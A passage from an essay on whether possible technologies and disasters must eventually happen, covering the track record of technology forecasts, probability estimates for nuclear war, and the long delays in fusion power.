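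When a forecast failed because a better alternative appeared, people often still got the benefit. Drivers navigate by satellite instead of by gyrocompass. Respondents in the fifth survey expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, by 2004, but the world got the internet instead. According to Yokoo's Japanese article, better alternatives accounted for about 30% of the failed communications topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. These cases don't contradict Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which concerns capabilities, but they do count against the idea that every possible technology will appear, because the success of one technology can remove the reason to build another.

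NISTEP's own topics have moved in the same direction. From 1987 to 2005, each survey included a topic on large amorphous silicon solar cells that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. The ninth survey instead covered cheap, large, thin-film cells with the same efficiency, and no longer specified the material.

Other topics kept the same wording from survey to survey, but their forecast dates moved later. For over thirty years, respondents expected a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body in about 15 to 20 years. In 1977 they expected it by 1993, in 1982 by 1999 or 2003 (the topic appeared in two fields), in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. Respondents to the ninth survey expected a drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032.

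A constant chance of success each year would produce this pattern. If there was an even chance of success within 16 years of 1977, the yearly chance was about 4.2%. At that rate, the expected remaining wait stays the same however many years have passed, and there is a one in four chance that the problem would still be unsolved after 32 years, in 2009. The repeated delays are therefore weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, and no evidence that a solution was getting closer.

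The unrealised topics as a group are harder to explain this way. The first and fifth surveys were 21 years apart. If unrealised topics typically had a hazard of 4% a year, more than half of those still unrealised at the fifth survey's age would have been realised by the first survey's age. The unrealised share would then have fallen from about 30% to about 13%, but it did not. This is only a rough check because the surveys differed in content, but it suggests that many of the unrealised topics had a hazard close to zero.

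### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, checked the list with a panel of technologists and futurists. The panel's eight judges independently graded each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

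About 45% of the forecasts were judged to have come true. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining were among the worst-rated. The human body may not be able to tolerate months of hibernation. But digging with nuclear bombs was technically possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both already tried it when the book came out. It still did not become a normal way to dig.

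Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would agree with about 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. He considered a more charitable reading, that they meant only that most items had perhaps a 65 to 90% chance, but rejected it because of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. To be more likely than these, the items on the first list would need probabilities above 83%.

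That seems right as a judgement of their confidence, but their skill is harder to assess. As Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for comparison. Many items were also vague, and the judges disagreed widely about one of these, new techniques for keeping fit. Kahn and Wiener also denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, although it is difficult to read the list any other way.

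Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included transport, aerospace, materials and health. The economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion in the late 1990s. In *The future is not what it used to be*, he wrote that a 1967 version of the list had correctly forecast fax machines, real-time banking and pocket phones, but that very few of the innovations outside electronics had happened. The forecasts that had not come true included artificial moons to light cities and programmed dreams.

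The Japanese surveys show the same pattern for computing, transport and energy. Health forecasts did better in them, perhaps because the surveys counted partial successes. The laws of physics allow electric cars and ocean mining as well as computers, so possibility in principle cannot explain why computing forecasts did so much better. Albright asked whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. If so, the forecasters succeeded because they had a steady trend to extend, which is much better evidence than knowing that faster computers are possible.

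Forecasts from before the Second World War did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Forecasts of no change were as accurate as forecasts of change, so blanket scepticism would have been no better than enthusiasm. People predicted the effects of new technologies significantly worse than they predicted the technologies themselves.

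*A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) checked the design of the surveys against six steps for a sound Delphi process, but a well-designed survey can still produce wrong forecasts.

### What a record of forecasts can test

All these studies score forecasts that somebody chose to write down. Experts mostly list things they expect or want, so a success rate of 70% applies to technologies that already had informed supporters. It cannot be extended to everything physics allows, which includes countless machines that nobody has reason to build. Nearly all of those would count as failures.

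Some features of the lists, however, make the forecasting record look worse. Yokoo notes that NISTEP's experts sometimes included deliberately challenging topics, and sometimes rival technologies that could not both be adopted, so not every topic could have come true. Most of the topics that failed for non-technical reasons also appeared in more than one survey, and preventing the spread of cancer counts as a failure in four surveys, so the 30% represents fewer separate failures than it seems to.

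Forecasters' scores cover only the technologies they listed, so omitting one doesn't lower a score. NISTEP's *科学技術予測調査の実施について* (2018) tracks how often certain terms appeared in the surveys. "Genome editing" first appeared in 2015, three years after CRISPR arrived and made it easy, although a 1992 topic had described inserting genes at any chosen place on a human chromosome. The number of topics that mentioned artificial intelligence or expert systems fell from 17 in 1992 to none in 2010, shortly before the field took off. Kahn and Wiener foresaw home terminals connected to a central computer but, as Kay points out, not the personal computer.

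The record can show how far to trust a group of experts' forecasts with dates, and which fields deserve more trust, but it doesn't give a success rate for possible technologies in general. It does refute one strong version of the argument, that a technology that is possible and that experts want will normally arrive within a few decades, more or less as they describe it. After 20 years, only about 18% of the topics in the Japanese surveys had been realized more or less as described.

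### Can "not yet" refute "eventually"?

All these numbers are consistent with the belief that everything possible will eventually happen, because the failed forecasts may still come true. Albright's scale had a grade for this, "Not Yet", but a forecast with that average grade did not count as accurate.

The defence is sometimes right. Kay listed effective control of appetite and weight among Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts, and added, "I wish they had been right." Drugs such as semaglutide, which American regulators approved for weight loss in 2021, now do this for many people. Programming by voice was on the Japanese list for 1996, and the 2009 panels attributed its failure to low need. People can now describe a program aloud to an AI system and get working code.

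The defence is also logically sound, because the claim, like Clarke's about ultra-intelligent machines, has no deadline. The opposite claim, that a technology will never arrive, is easier to refute, since one success is enough.

If a success would make a claim more probable, then by the rules of probability the absence of a success must make it less probable, even if only slightly. A person who cites rockets and computers as evidence that possible things get built therefore has to count the absence of hibernation and undersea colonies as evidence against that claim. They can't dismiss these failures on the grounds that there is always more time and still count the successes.

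How much each year without a technology should lower someone's confidence in it depends on how long a wait they expected. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a technology will arrive eventually, and thinks that if it does, it has an even chance of arriving in any given 30 years of waiting. After 100 years without it, they should be only 47% sure. Someone who is also 90% sure but expects an average wait of 10,000 years should still be almost 90% sure after the same century. But on this second view, the technology had less than a 1% chance of arriving during that century, which is little reason to prepare for it.

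It is coherent to treat a technology as near or as indefinitely far off, but it is a mistake to call it near when asking people to prepare for it and indefinitely far off when it fails to appear. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability and a date. Kahn and Wiener more or less did so, which is why Albright's panel could show that they were wrong.

The latest Japanese survey, which NISTEP began in 2024, covers 836 topics with a horizon of 2055. Respondents estimate when each technology will first work somewhere in the world and when it will be in use in Japan. For either question, they can answer that it will never happen.

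## Was nuclear war ever a mathematical certainty?

Forecasters mostly list technologies that people want, so their record is little help with the accident version of the argument, which concerns disasters that people try to avoid. The best-known example of that version is the claim that nuclear war is bound to happen. In 1960, according to The Strategist, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", but the decade passed without one. The economist Kenneth Boulding set no deadline. According to *The probability of nuclear war, the philosophy of time* (1988), he argued in 1972 that anyone who cannot absolutely exclude a nuclear war must give it a positive probability, and so seems to accept that it will happen at some time.

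In 1985 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, presented the claim as a proof.

### Hellman's proof

Hellman's model has two states, global war and armed defence. Armed defence covers peace, limited wars and everything else short of a world war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. Hellman argued that nuclear weapons had made global war an absorbing state, one the world could not leave, because another world war would probably end civilisation. He adopted this as a hypothesis, without claiming to have proved it, on the grounds that engineers should assume the worst when lives are at stake.

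He then argued that the chance of entering global war was above zero. American presidents from Truman onwards had threatened to use nuclear weapons or considered it, in Korea, Berlin, Vietnam and elsewhere, and Soviet leaders had probably been tempted too. Missiles and computers could also fail on any day.

The last step is repetition. Someone who tosses a coin repeatedly and dies the first time it shows heads has a 99.9999% chance of dying within 20 tosses. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of dying within 20 pulls is 97.4%. A smaller chance on each try only delays the death. Hellman saw every threat, every small war and every day on which a warning system could fail as another pull of the trigger. He concluded that global war is inevitable so long as its chance "stays bigger than zero".

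If the chance of war is the same every year, a first nuclear world war is certain whether or not it is an absorbing state, one from which no one can recover. Hellman assumed that it is, but Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, sees no credible scenario in which such a war leaves too few survivors to repopulate the Earth.

The weak point is his claim that it does not matter "whether the probability varies with time". That is true if the danger rises and falls around a steady average, as it might when crises come and go. But if the danger keeps falling fast enough, war may never happen. Suppose a player of Russian roulette doubles the number of chambers after every pull. The chance of death is 1/6, then 1/12, then 1/24, and so on, which gives the player about a 70% chance of surviving an endless game. Scouras avoids the mistake by writing that even a very low yearly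 likelihood leads to near certainty if it is "nondecreasing".

Hellman also wrote that a new strategy with a lower risk would not save the world in the long run. That is true if the risk falls once and then stays level. Avenhaus and colleagues showed that if the risk instead falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. But that probability goes to 1 if the yearly reductions shrink at a constant rate. If a 1% risk is cut by 20% in the first year, 16% in the second, 12.8% in the third and so on, it levels off at about 0.35% a year, and war is eventually certain again. In this model, a government that reduces the risk for a generation and then stops has only postponed the war.

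Hellman's remedy was a third state, a world beyond war, in which people have given up war completely. He made this state absorbing as well, which means war is no longer certain. If each year the world has a 1% chance of falling into global war and a 2% chance of moving beyond war, the chance that it ends in war is one third. So the proof shows at most that war is certain if nothing important changes. Hellman partly acknowledged this by calling the war inevitable "on our current path".

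The remedy also has to be perfect, because by his reasoning any constant chance of a world beyond war slipping back into armed defence would make global war certain again. The Strategist points out that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons. Avenhaus and colleagues' condition is easier to meet in one respect, because the risk never has to reach zero, but people have to keep reducing it for ever.

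### What 77 quiet years can show

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, which made war between two nuclear-armed countries possible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. The table gives the probability of that record under several constant hazards, and how long it would take for war to become 95% likely under each.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 77 years | Years until war is 95% likely |
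|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | about 3,000 |
| 0.3% | 79% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 46% | about 300 |
| 3% | 10% | about 98 |
| 10% | 0.03% | about 28 |

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 all but rules out a constant annual risk of 10%. It also counts against 3%, but not decisively, because a 3% annual risk would still leave about a 10% chance of no war over that period. Someone who in 1949 thought annual risks of 0.3%, 1% and 3% equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 59%, 34% and 7%.

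These years are even less useful for deciding whether the hazard is constant or shrinking, which is where Hellman and Avenhaus and colleagues disagree. A hazard that started at 1% in 1949 and fell by 2% of its value each year would have left a 67% chance of peace until now, against 46% for a constant 1%. Peace until now is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the falling hazard, although only the constant hazard makes war eventually certain. Telling the two apart would require knowing how dangerous individual years were.

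### How near were the near misses?

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman later suggested treating each year as a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails tells us little about the risk, but it helps to know whether any of the coins teetered on edge before falling, meaning that war came close that year.

His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. That one crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. The crash began when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank. Before then, Concorde's tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had pierced a tank. An engineer could therefore have seen the danger before the crash.

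The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious example of a crisis that could have gone either way. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain, who thought war might already have begun, ordered the torpedo armed before others talked him down. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would be used, because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire. But *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) points out that, according to other accounts, the submarine never came close to launching.

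The people who managed the crisis also disagreed. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at no more than one in 100 when he wrote about the crisis 26 years later. Douglas Dillon, another member of the committee that advised Kennedy, said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. During the crisis, none of them knew about the submarine's torpedo or the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. Scouras thinks one could still defend either Kennedy's figure or Bundy's, even knowing about these weapons.

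Baum and colleagues, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gathered 60 historical incidents and built a model with 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war might begin. In one main branch of the model, a government knowingly strikes first. In the other, it strikes first while believing it is retaliating, perhaps because of a false alarm. The model can combine the probabilities of the separate steps into a total, but Baum and colleagues declined to supply those probabilities, saying this would take considerable guesswork. Estimating them would require judging how close each incident came to war. They note that Lewis and colleagues (2014) think many came quite close, while Tertrais (2017) thinks none has come close since the Second World War.

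The political scientist John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that people overstate the danger of nuclear war. In his view, the major powers no longer wanted another world war after 1945, with or without nuclear weapons, and neither superpower wanted anything badly enough to start one. A false alarm is less dangerous if it reaches leaders who don't want to fight and have no reason to expect an attack. The failure of confident predictions such as Snow's fits this view.

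The long peace is also consistent with a fall in risk, but does not establish one. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) cites a count of nine wars between 1495 and 1945 that involved at least two thirds of the great powers. That is a 2.6% chance of such a war starting in each year that began without one. If nothing had changed in 1945, there would still have been about a 12% chance of reaching 2026 without another. Mueller has other evidence, chiefly about what leaders wanted, and the risk may well have fallen. But if it remains above zero and does not keep falling, Hellman's conclusion still follows, over a much longer period.

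### Estimates of the yearly risk

By 2020 Hellman had moved from proof to estimating the risk. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, by which he meant anything from roughly 0.3% to 3%. He reached this figure by ruling out rates ten times higher and ten times lower. At 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years. At 0.1% a year, current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war, which he found too optimistic. The vast majority of the roughly 1,000 people he had asked informally agreed with him on both points.

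Only his upper limit comes from the record. A risk of 0.1% a year predicts 77 years without nuclear war better than a risk of 1% does. The argument against a risk as low as 0.1% depends on the near misses, and people disagree about how close those came to war.

Hellman still used a constant risk, though he knew that the real risk had varied enormously. He thought the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He used a constant because nobody can tell when the next crisis will come. That seems sensible for the coming decade or two, because an average is the best anyone can do. But it is a poor reason to expect the same average in a thousand years, and the claim of certainty depends on that expectation.

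Lundgren tried to estimate the risk from the incidents. For crises, he started at 21%, halfway between Kennedy's and Bundy's figures. He then lowered this because the Cuban crisis had passed without a major military attack, and because the Cold War's other crises, which he counted together as equal to one more Cuban crisis, had also ended safely. This left a 14% risk of war from crises during the whole Cold War.

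For accidents and false alarms, Lundgren weighted each incident by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack. The weights added up to 100, and he counted one actual mistake. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Petrov was right, since sunlight had set off the sensors, but he had no hard evidence at the time. Lundgren therefore treated the incident as a failure of the Soviet system that Petrov's instinct had happened to correct. From these inputs, he calculated a 35% risk of war by accident.

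Lundgren estimated that crises and accidents together created a 44% chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. When he also included conventional wars that might have broken out and crises that might have come at worse moments, his estimate rose to 61%, or 2.1% a year.

These estimates depend heavily on which incidents and assumptions go into them. Without the Petrov incident, the risk from accidents falls from 35% to 15%, and the total from 44% to about 27%. Lundgren also halved or doubled each of his main assumptions. The 44% total fell to 7% when all of them were optimistic and rose to 91% when all were pessimistic. He maintained that the central figures were still the best available, which may be true, but the range is wide enough to fit almost any view of how dangerous the Cold War was.

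Other methods mostly give lower figures. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, was 5%, which works out at about 0.24% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. It gives about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war, and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

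Some of the spread in estimates comes from differing definitions, since a war that kills 10 million people is rarer than one that involves a single bomb. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. According to Scouras, their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Formal models can be just as imprecise. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) lists one with a range from 0.0001% to 7% a year. Graves points out that the top of this range cannot have applied throughout the nuclear age, because it would have made a war 99% likely within 70 years.

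Apart from such extremes, the record does not rule out any of these estimates. If the annual risk is a constant 0.24%, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is 83%, and at Lundgren's 2.1% it is about 20%.

### Only survivors can count the quiet years

Another problem with the record is that nobody would be here to count the years if a nuclear war had killed everyone, so anyone who looks back will find that it didn't happen. If 1,000 copies of the world in 1949 each had a 3% chance of such a war every year, about 96 would be left after 77 years. People in all 96 would see that no such war had happened, and they might conclude that nuclear weapons were fairly safe.

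How much this matters depends partly on how many people would survive a war. In Lundgren's worst case, a nuclear winter follows the war and 80% of the world's population dies. The other 20% would know that a war had happened. Suppose you reason as if you were a randomly chosen living person who has just learned that no war has happened. If a war would kill nobody, this discovery favours a 0.3% risk over a 3% risk by about eight to one. If a war would kill 80% of people, the ratio drops to less than three to one. If it would kill everyone, the discovery provides no evidence for either risk over the other.

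Philosophers have not settled whether this reasoning is right. A low risk leaves more people alive, so your being alive is arguably itself evidence of a low risk. Counting that evidence too exactly cancels the first effect, and the factor returns to eight to one. The problem is smaller if Scouras is correct that humanity would survive, but it remains, because a war could still kill a large share of the people who might have counted the years.

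In a footnote, Hellman concedes that a 10% yearly risk might need reconsidering if the world survived by luck, as Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, believed. Luck alone doesn't make that figure more plausible, because Hellman's one chance in 500 is already the probability of being that lucky. Belief in a high risk needs some other support, which near misses could provide, since most of the witnesses survive them.

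### Is the danger shrinking?

Whether war is certain depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling, and it did not fall steadily during the Cold War. In Lundgren's model, the yearly risk of accidental war outside crises was about 27 times higher after 1976 than before, because both sides had moved towards launching their missiles on warning of an attack. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to nuclear war, does not measure that risk. Scouras notes that the Cuban crisis came in a period when the clock indicated declining danger. The number of nuclear powers has also grown, from five in 1970 to nine since 2006 by Graves's count, which is a reason not to assume that the risk is declining. But Graves's conclusion that any model with a constant or declining risk is probably wrong goes too far, since more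 nuclear powers could coincide with better safeguards or calmer relations.

Arms control gave little support to that assumption in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, as *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted. President Trump declined President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits while they worked out a new agreement, and by December no negotiations had begun, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

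On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the wording about nuclear war in November 1985, the year of Hellman's proof, as Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*.

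Treaties are only an indirect sign of the risk of nuclear war. Scouras argues that nobody knows for sure whether smaller arsenals make war less likely, because a less terrible war might also be less frightening to start. The end of New START therefore does not prove that the danger has grown, although the two largest nuclear powers have dropped one of the main methods they had used to limit it.

The risk of nuclear war does not seem to have fallen rapidly. If it had been 1% in 1985 and had fallen by a fifth every year, as in Richard Garwin's hopeful calculation, it would now be about one in a million. Recent forecasts are thousands of times higher. A slow decline remains possible. If the risk had fallen by 2% a year instead, it would now be about 0.44%, well within the range of current estimates.

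If the annual risk of nuclear war started at 0.44% and kept falling by 2% a year, the chance of a war in the next 20 years would be 7%, compared with 8% if the risk stayed constant. Over an unlimited future, the chance would be about 20% with the falling risk, but war would be certain with the constant one.

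## Why is fusion power late when its physics is sound?

The first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, showed that people could release energy by fusing light atoms, as the sun does. Since then, anyone forecasting fusion power has only had to argue that engineers could control the reaction. Engineers are still trying, and no fusion power station exists.

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference in Geneva with an argument close to the one from "possible" to "eventual", but he added a date. People could already get fusion energy from the hydrogen bomb, he said, and "no basic scientific knowledge in our possession today" showed that they could not get it in a controlled way (reprinted in IAEA, 2008). He called the technological problems formidable. But less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi built the first fission reactor, and Bhabha predicted that someone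 would find a method for controlled fusion within two decades.

The predicted date for fusion power came from a misleading comparison with fission. Fermi's reactor worked at room temperature once it held enough uranium and graphite. Controlled fusion needs fuel about ten times hotter than the centre of the sun, and in 1955 nobody knew how to contain it.

### How hot, how dense and for how long

The easiest fusion reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to produce a helium nucleus and a neutron. The hydrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The neutron leaves the plasma with about 80% of the energy released. The helium nucleus carries the other 20% and, because it is charged, can stay in the plasma and heat it.

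In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out when this is enough. Take a plasma with n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T, measured in units of energy. Nuclei and electrons together hold 3nT of heat per cubic metre. The confinement time τ is how long the plasma would take to lose that heat at its current rate of loss, so heat leaks out at a rate of 3nT/τ. Fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the density. It is n²⟨σv⟩/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. If each reaction leaves an energy E in the plasma, the plasma keeps itself hot once

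n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ 3nT/τ, or equivalently nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩E).

Physicists call this state ignition and the condition the Lawson criterion. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, however, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) note that Lawson was calculating the requirements for a useful reactor, which he assumed needed an energy gain of 2.

Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ, which sums up a plasma's performance in one number. For deuterium and tritium, ignition needs a triple product of at least about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. (A keV, or kiloelectronvolt, corresponds to about 12 million degrees.) Breaking even, with as much fusion power coming out as heating power going in, needs a lower triple product, about 10²¹ in a realistic magnetic machine at around 20 keV.

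The conditions for fusion can be reached in more than one way. ITER, a giant experimental machine under construction in France, will use magnets to hold a plasma about 250,000 times thinner than air. Its designers expect a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a temperature of 20 keV and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, which multiply to 7.4 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, instead uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which has to burn in about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

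Density and time can substitute for each other, but temperature can't substitute for either. The American experiment MagLIF exceeded 10²¹ in 2018 but still fell far short of breaking even, because its fuel was at only 2.6 keV.

### Seventy years of dates

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha: a method for controlled fusion by 1975 | Megawatts of fusion power in 1991, a net gain in 2022 |
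| 1958 | Peter Thonemann, a British fusion scientist: break-even may take ten years | A net gain in 2022 |
| 1976 | US plan, reference case: a demonstration reactor in 1998 | No country has one |
| 2006 | ITER: first plasma in 2016 | Now due in the 2030s |
| 2010 | ITER: deuterium-tritium fuel in 2027 | Now due in 2039 |
| 2021 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems: its SPARC machine running in 2025 | Not yet running in August 2026 |

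How late Bhabha was depends on what he predicted. In 1991 the European machine JET released 1.7 megawatts of controlled fusion power, using 14 megawatts of heating. This arguably fulfilled the prediction as he worded it, 16 years late. But TIME magazine reported that he had predicted useful electric power by 1975 and considered this conservative, and that version of the forecast is still unfulfilled.

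In early 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research, told reporters he was "90 per cent certain" that a machine called ZETA had produced fusion, and one newspaper announced "A sun of our own". Physicists soon found that instabilities in the plasma, not heat, had produced most of the neutrons. By September Cockcroft agreed with Thonemann that even after break-even it would probably take another ten years to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. An IAEA official wrote in a memorandum that industrial fusion was "very far away" and that perhaps none of the approaches tried so far would work.

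ITER has repeatedly postponed its first use of deuterium-tritium fuel, which was 17 years away in the 2010 schedule, 19 in the 2016 schedule and 15 in the 2024 schedule. SPARC's schedule has slipped by less. Both machines are tokamaks, which use magnets to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel.

An old joke about such delays says that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. The joke doesn't seem to have a single source, and the number varies. *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn* (Dina, 2026) gives it as 30, while in *Less Than 10 Years?* (August, 2026) the enthusiasts say ten and the cynics roll their eyes. Bhabha may have told an early version. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next Geneva conference asked him how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." That kept roughly to his original date, whereas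 in the joke the date keeps moving back. Official target dates did move back. In 1976 the American reference date for a demonstration reactor was 22 years away, and by 1990 the target was 2020, thirty years away.

### Four meanings of "fusion works"

Part of the confusion about whether fusion has arrived comes from the word "works", which can mean any of four things:

- The reaction releases more energy than the lasers or heaters delivered to the fuel and its container.
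- The plant produces more energy than it uses.
- The plant supplies electricity reliably, month after month.
- The electricity is cheap enough to compete.

Only NIF has done even the first of these. Its progress looks like this, from the figures of Wurzel and Hsu and of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026):

| Shot | Laser energy in | Fusion energy out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 MJ | 0.014 MJ | 0.01 |
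| August 2021 | 1.9 MJ | 1.3 MJ | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.1 MJ | 1.5 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

The gain compares fusion energy with laser light, and making the light takes far more energy than it carries. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, told a seminar that the facility drew more than 300 to 400 megajoules from the grid for the December 2022 shot. The shot produced about 1% of that as fusion energy. If the record shot used as much, it produced 2 to 3%, as heat, and a power station would lose more than half of that heat in turning it into electricity. These figures are a little unfair to laser fusion, because NIF exists mainly for nuclear weapons research and nobody designed its lasers to save power. But a plant that only matched NIF's record gain of 4 would need lasers more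 efficient than any that exist, so the gain has to rise a great deal too.

Reliability is further off. The record shot used the same design as one that had yielded 5 megajoules two months earlier, and the laboratory attributes the difference to a better target and laser delivery. Later ignition shots, which had other purposes, yielded 2.4 and 3.6 megajoules. A laser power station would have to fire several times a second, and nearly every shot would have to work. It would also have to make its own tritium from lithium, since natural tritium is extremely scarce, and its walls would have to withstand years of neutron bombardment.

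### Where things stood in 2026

Debris has damaged the optics at NIF. *National Ignition Facility Update*, by the facility's director (Brunton, 2026), reports that funding delays prevented repairs that would have avoided the damage, and that the facility cut its maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while staff refurbished the worst-affected beamlines. In March 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) still gave the record fusion yield as 8.6 megajoules. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules of laser energy, due in 2032 if funded, should raise the yield to more than 30 megajoules. That would increase the gain to about 12, but the output would still be far below the energy the facility draws from the grid.

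Private companies announced several records in 2026, all of them short of the gain that NIF has already achieved. In June General Fusion (2026), a Canadian company that compresses plasma mechanically, named a temperature of 1 keV as its next milestone. According to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026), the company announced in October that it had passed that milestone. ITER is aiming for a temperature about twenty times as high. According to Proctor's *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (2026), the Californian company Fuse reported 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot, the most by any fusion company. That number of neutrons corresponds to a few joules of fusion energy at most, and NIF's best shot released over two million times as much.

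SPARC is the machine most likely to produce net fusion energy soon. In August 2026 its builders expected to start it "in coming months". Shankland (2026) writes for the company in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, but gives specific reasons for its confidence. SPARC is designed for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still break even. The magnets, which outside physicists had considered the main risk, have worked in tests. The machine could also break even either with its magnets at full strength and an ordinary plasma, or with weaker magnets and a plasma that holds its heat better.

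But Shankland goes too far in writing that break-even will prove the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations needed for the company's power plants. SPARC will run in pulses and generate no electricity, so it cannot show that a plant would run for months or that anyone could afford it. The company has nevertheless applied to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that some 70% of fusion firms expect commercial electricity by then, though these firms also have investors to convince.

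### Plasma, money or cheaper power?

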